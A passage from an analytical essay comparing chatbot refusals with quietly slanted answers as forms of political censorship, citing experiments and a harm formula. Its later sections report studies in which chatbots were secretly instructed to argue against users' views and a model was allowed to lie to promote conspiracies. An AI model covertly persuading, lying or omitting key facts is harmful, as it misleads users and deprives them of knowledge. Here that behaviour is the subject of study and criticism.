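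People also infer less from silence than Milgrom's buyer does. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a similar game in a laboratory. Senders disclosed their private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, because a model that refuses a question doesn't later reveal the answer. Users therefore can't easily learn what its refusals mean, and most people who get one will probably end up closer to 50% than to 90%. That weakens the case for refusals, but in the example a reader who ignores a refusal is still better off than one who trusts a denial.

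### The true facts in a slanted answer

The worked example treats knowledge as a single yes-or-no question, which makes slant look more harmful than it is. A real answer contains many statements, and most of them can be true even if the answer is slanted. From the misleading answer about Qin Gang, users could at least learn that China had changed its foreign minister, which a refusal would not have told them.

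Even heavily censored answers contain some information. In one test by Casademunt and colleagues, a model's ordinary answers gave 26% of the facts on the researchers' lists. That is four or five of the about 17 facts listed per question, whereas a bare refusal gives none. Those facts may include a name or date that the reader can search for. A reader who already distrusts the model can use them and ignore its praise for the government.

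Counting facts can also be misleading, because some facts matter far more than others. An account of 1989 that omits the killings might even be more believable if its dates and names are accurate. So the number of true facts matters less than whether the reader gets the main point right.

Filters also do harm by blocking permitted questions, which a model that slanted only its answers on forbidden subjects would still answer normally. In the earlier example, a filter made about five wrong blocks for every correct one. If losing a harmless answer did a fifth as much damage as losing a forbidden one, the wrong blocks would do about as much damage in total as the intended censorship.

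### Whether people look elsewhere

A refusal does the most good when it leads people to a better source, but they must be able to reach that source and be interested enough to use it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave students in China free access to the uncensored internet and found that access alone didn't lead them to seek out politically sensitive information.

For four months, some students could also earn $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the New York Times, according to Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. After the payments stopped, these students still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on major foreign news sites than students who had only received access. By the end of the experiment, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep the access.

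The reading changed what the students knew. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, the newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and were more pessimistic about China's economy and government. But they passed on little of this to others, so people who didn't look for themselves mostly remained uninformed.

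The effect lasted after the payments stopped, so the students seem to have been unaware of what they were missing rather than uninterested in it. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look."

A slanted answer probably makes this problem worse, because it leaves people thinking that nothing is missing. People who get a refusal learn that there may be something to find, but usually not where to find it, so most may do nothing. The comparison with the students isn't exact, because someone who asks a chatbot about an event already wants to know about it and may be more willing to search.

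### Visible and invisible censorship

Censors have long exploited people's reluctance to search. In Farrell's interview *China is weaponizing online distraction*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts describes two methods that China uses besides fear. "Friction" makes information harder to reach, for example by slowing a website or moving a page down the search results. "Flooding" distracts people with large amounts of other material. Both work because internet users are impatient, so even small obstacles can change what they read.

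Quiet slant resembles flooding, since the reader gets something else to read in place of the missing fact. It may be even more effective in one respect, because a chatbot usually gives a single answer, while a user of a flooded social network might still see a true post by accident.

Refusals resemble friction, but users are more likely to notice them, and Roberts thinks people generally dislike being censored. Visible censorship can draw attention to the banned material because it suggests that a government has something to hide. It can also frighten people. A user in China who gets a political refusal might conclude that the subject is dangerous and stop asking, especially since the national standard requires services to suspend users who keep entering forbidden material.

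Roberts and Will Hobbs studied a case in which visible censorship partly backfired. China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. They used posts tagged with a location in mainland China to estimate how many people were getting around the block. According to Lantern, they found that 53% of previously active Instagram users kept using it. On the day of the block, the number of people posting on Twitter from mainland China rose by about 30%, and the number of new accounts rose by more than 600%.

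China had blocked Twitter for years, and many of Twitter's new users there may have had no interest in politics. They wanted to keep using Instagram, so they installed software that also unlocked other blocked sites. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It doesn't require anyone to be angry about censorship or curious about what the government is hiding.

The gateway effect depends on blocking something that people use often and can't easily replace. The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for evading censorship, points out that Instagram users could have installed the same software earlier but did so only after the block. Political refusals rarely give people such a strong reason to look for an alternative. Someone who uses DeepSeek mainly for homework and emails loses almost nothing when it won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

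The effect would probably be larger if a company suddenly made a popular chatbot refuse ordinary requests, because its users would switch to other services. Some of those services might answer political questions more fully. Narrow, predictable refusals don't push users to switch, so they may be nearly as effective as slant at keeping most people uninformed.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The argument against slant so far assumes that people believe what a model writes. The largest test of covert influence in everyday use found only a small effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three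 groups for eight more weeks.

One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject only when it fitted the conversation, such as in discussions of jobs or personal finances. The other two groups used the same service without the instruction. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

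| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is small and may be zero, since the margin of error on the one-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Rarity doesn't fully explain the weaker effect, though. For people who did see the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still far below that of the open conversation. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

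The covert group was slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, but their trust in it didn't fall measurably. This is some evidence that mild slant doesn't quickly destroy trust in a model's other answers, although few participants can have known what the chatbot had done.

These results make it less likely that a company could quietly change people's political opinions by adding an instruction to its chatbot. They are less relevant when someone asks directly about a censored subject, because the chatbot in the experiment had to wait for a suitable moment in the conversation, while a model that slants its answers about 1989 can do so whenever a user asks about it.

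An earlier part of the same experiment comes closer to that situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to present social media either positively or in a balanced way. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101. The two effects involve different subjects and questions, but the comparison suggests covert slant has more influence when the conversation is about the slanted subject.

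### From opinions to facts

Velez and colleagues measured what people wanted the government to do. Participants could reject an argument about basic income because it conflicted with their values or their own experience. Factual beliefs about unfamiliar events may be easier to change, because someone who has never heard of an event has no comparable basis for rejecting a false account of it. The experiment didn't test factual knowledge, so it can't show whether this is true.

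It also tested added arguments, which users notice more easily than missing facts. And omission can do harm without changing anyone's opinion. A reader who asks about the 1989 killings and still knows nothing about them afterwards will show no change of belief in a survey, although the answer deprived them of the chance to learn.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on factual beliefs. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model was allowed to lie, and it could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants' confidence was also clearly misplaced, since those who heard arguments for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI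 than those who heard arguments against it.

More encouragingly, a later correction reversed the false beliefs, so the damage need not last if a correction reaches the reader. The conspiracy arguments also had little effect on participants' practice social media posts, while the arguments against conspiracies had a large positive effect. False beliefs from a chatbot may therefore spread less than feared.

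When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. But this is weak evidence that censorship through slant is fairly harmless when every sentence is true, because a model can hide something that happened just by leaving it out, while it is hard to argue for something that never happened using only true statements.

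These conversations were also attempts at persuasion on a chosen subject, so they resemble the open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues more than an ordinary factual exchange. They show that a model can create false beliefs, but not how often slanted answers do so in everyday use.

### When slant is worse than a refusal

The main disagreement can be reduced to a few quantities. Let the harm of knowing nothing about an event be 1. Let h be the harm of believing a false or misleading account of it, and b the value of the true facts that come with that account. After a refusal, a share r of readers find a full account elsewhere. After a slanted answer, a share s do. The average harm per reader is then

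refusal: 1 − r

slant: (1 − s)(h − b)

If nobody looks elsewhere, slant is worse only when h − b is greater than 1, that is, when the misleading account does more damage than ignorance even after allowing for the true facts. If 10% of readers find a full account after a refusal and 2% do after a slanted answer, the threshold is only slightly lower, at about 0.92 (0.90 / 0.98). If half the readers find a full account after a refusal and the 2% stays the same, the threshold drops to about 0.51.

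Refusals therefore have a large advantage only if many people search for the answer elsewhere after getting one. Chen and Yang's research gives reason to doubt that they do, at least without encouragement. For most readers, the comparison then depends on whether a misleading account is worse than none, which varies with the subject.

An answer about 1989 that leaves out the killings gives a seriously false impression, and the remaining facts do little to make up for it. If we set h at 2 and b at 0.3, h − b is 1.7, well above the threshold. Calling Qin Gang's removal a normal rotation distorts less, and the reader still learns the most important fact. If we set h at 1.2 and b at 0.6, h − b is 0.6, so the slanted answer does less harm than a refusal unless roughly 40% or more of readers would have looked elsewhere. These values are illustrative, and people who care more about avoiding error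 than about gaining knowledge will choose a higher h.

The formula leaves out some harms. Slant can damage trust in a model's true answers and discredit witnesses, and filters block harmless questions. The formula also assumes that readers trust the slanted account, but those who know a model's habits can discount its praise and keep the facts, which lowers h.

A slanted denial of a well-documented atrocity is probably the most harmful case, especially for readers who know little about the subject and have no other source. For smaller distortions, a refusal or a clumsy filter could easily do more harm than slant. Developers can also make refusals less harmful by increasing r. A refusal could state that the model is withholding something and name a source the reader can reach. This would give readers the direction that Yang thought people needed, though a Chinese service could hardly offer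 it about 1989.
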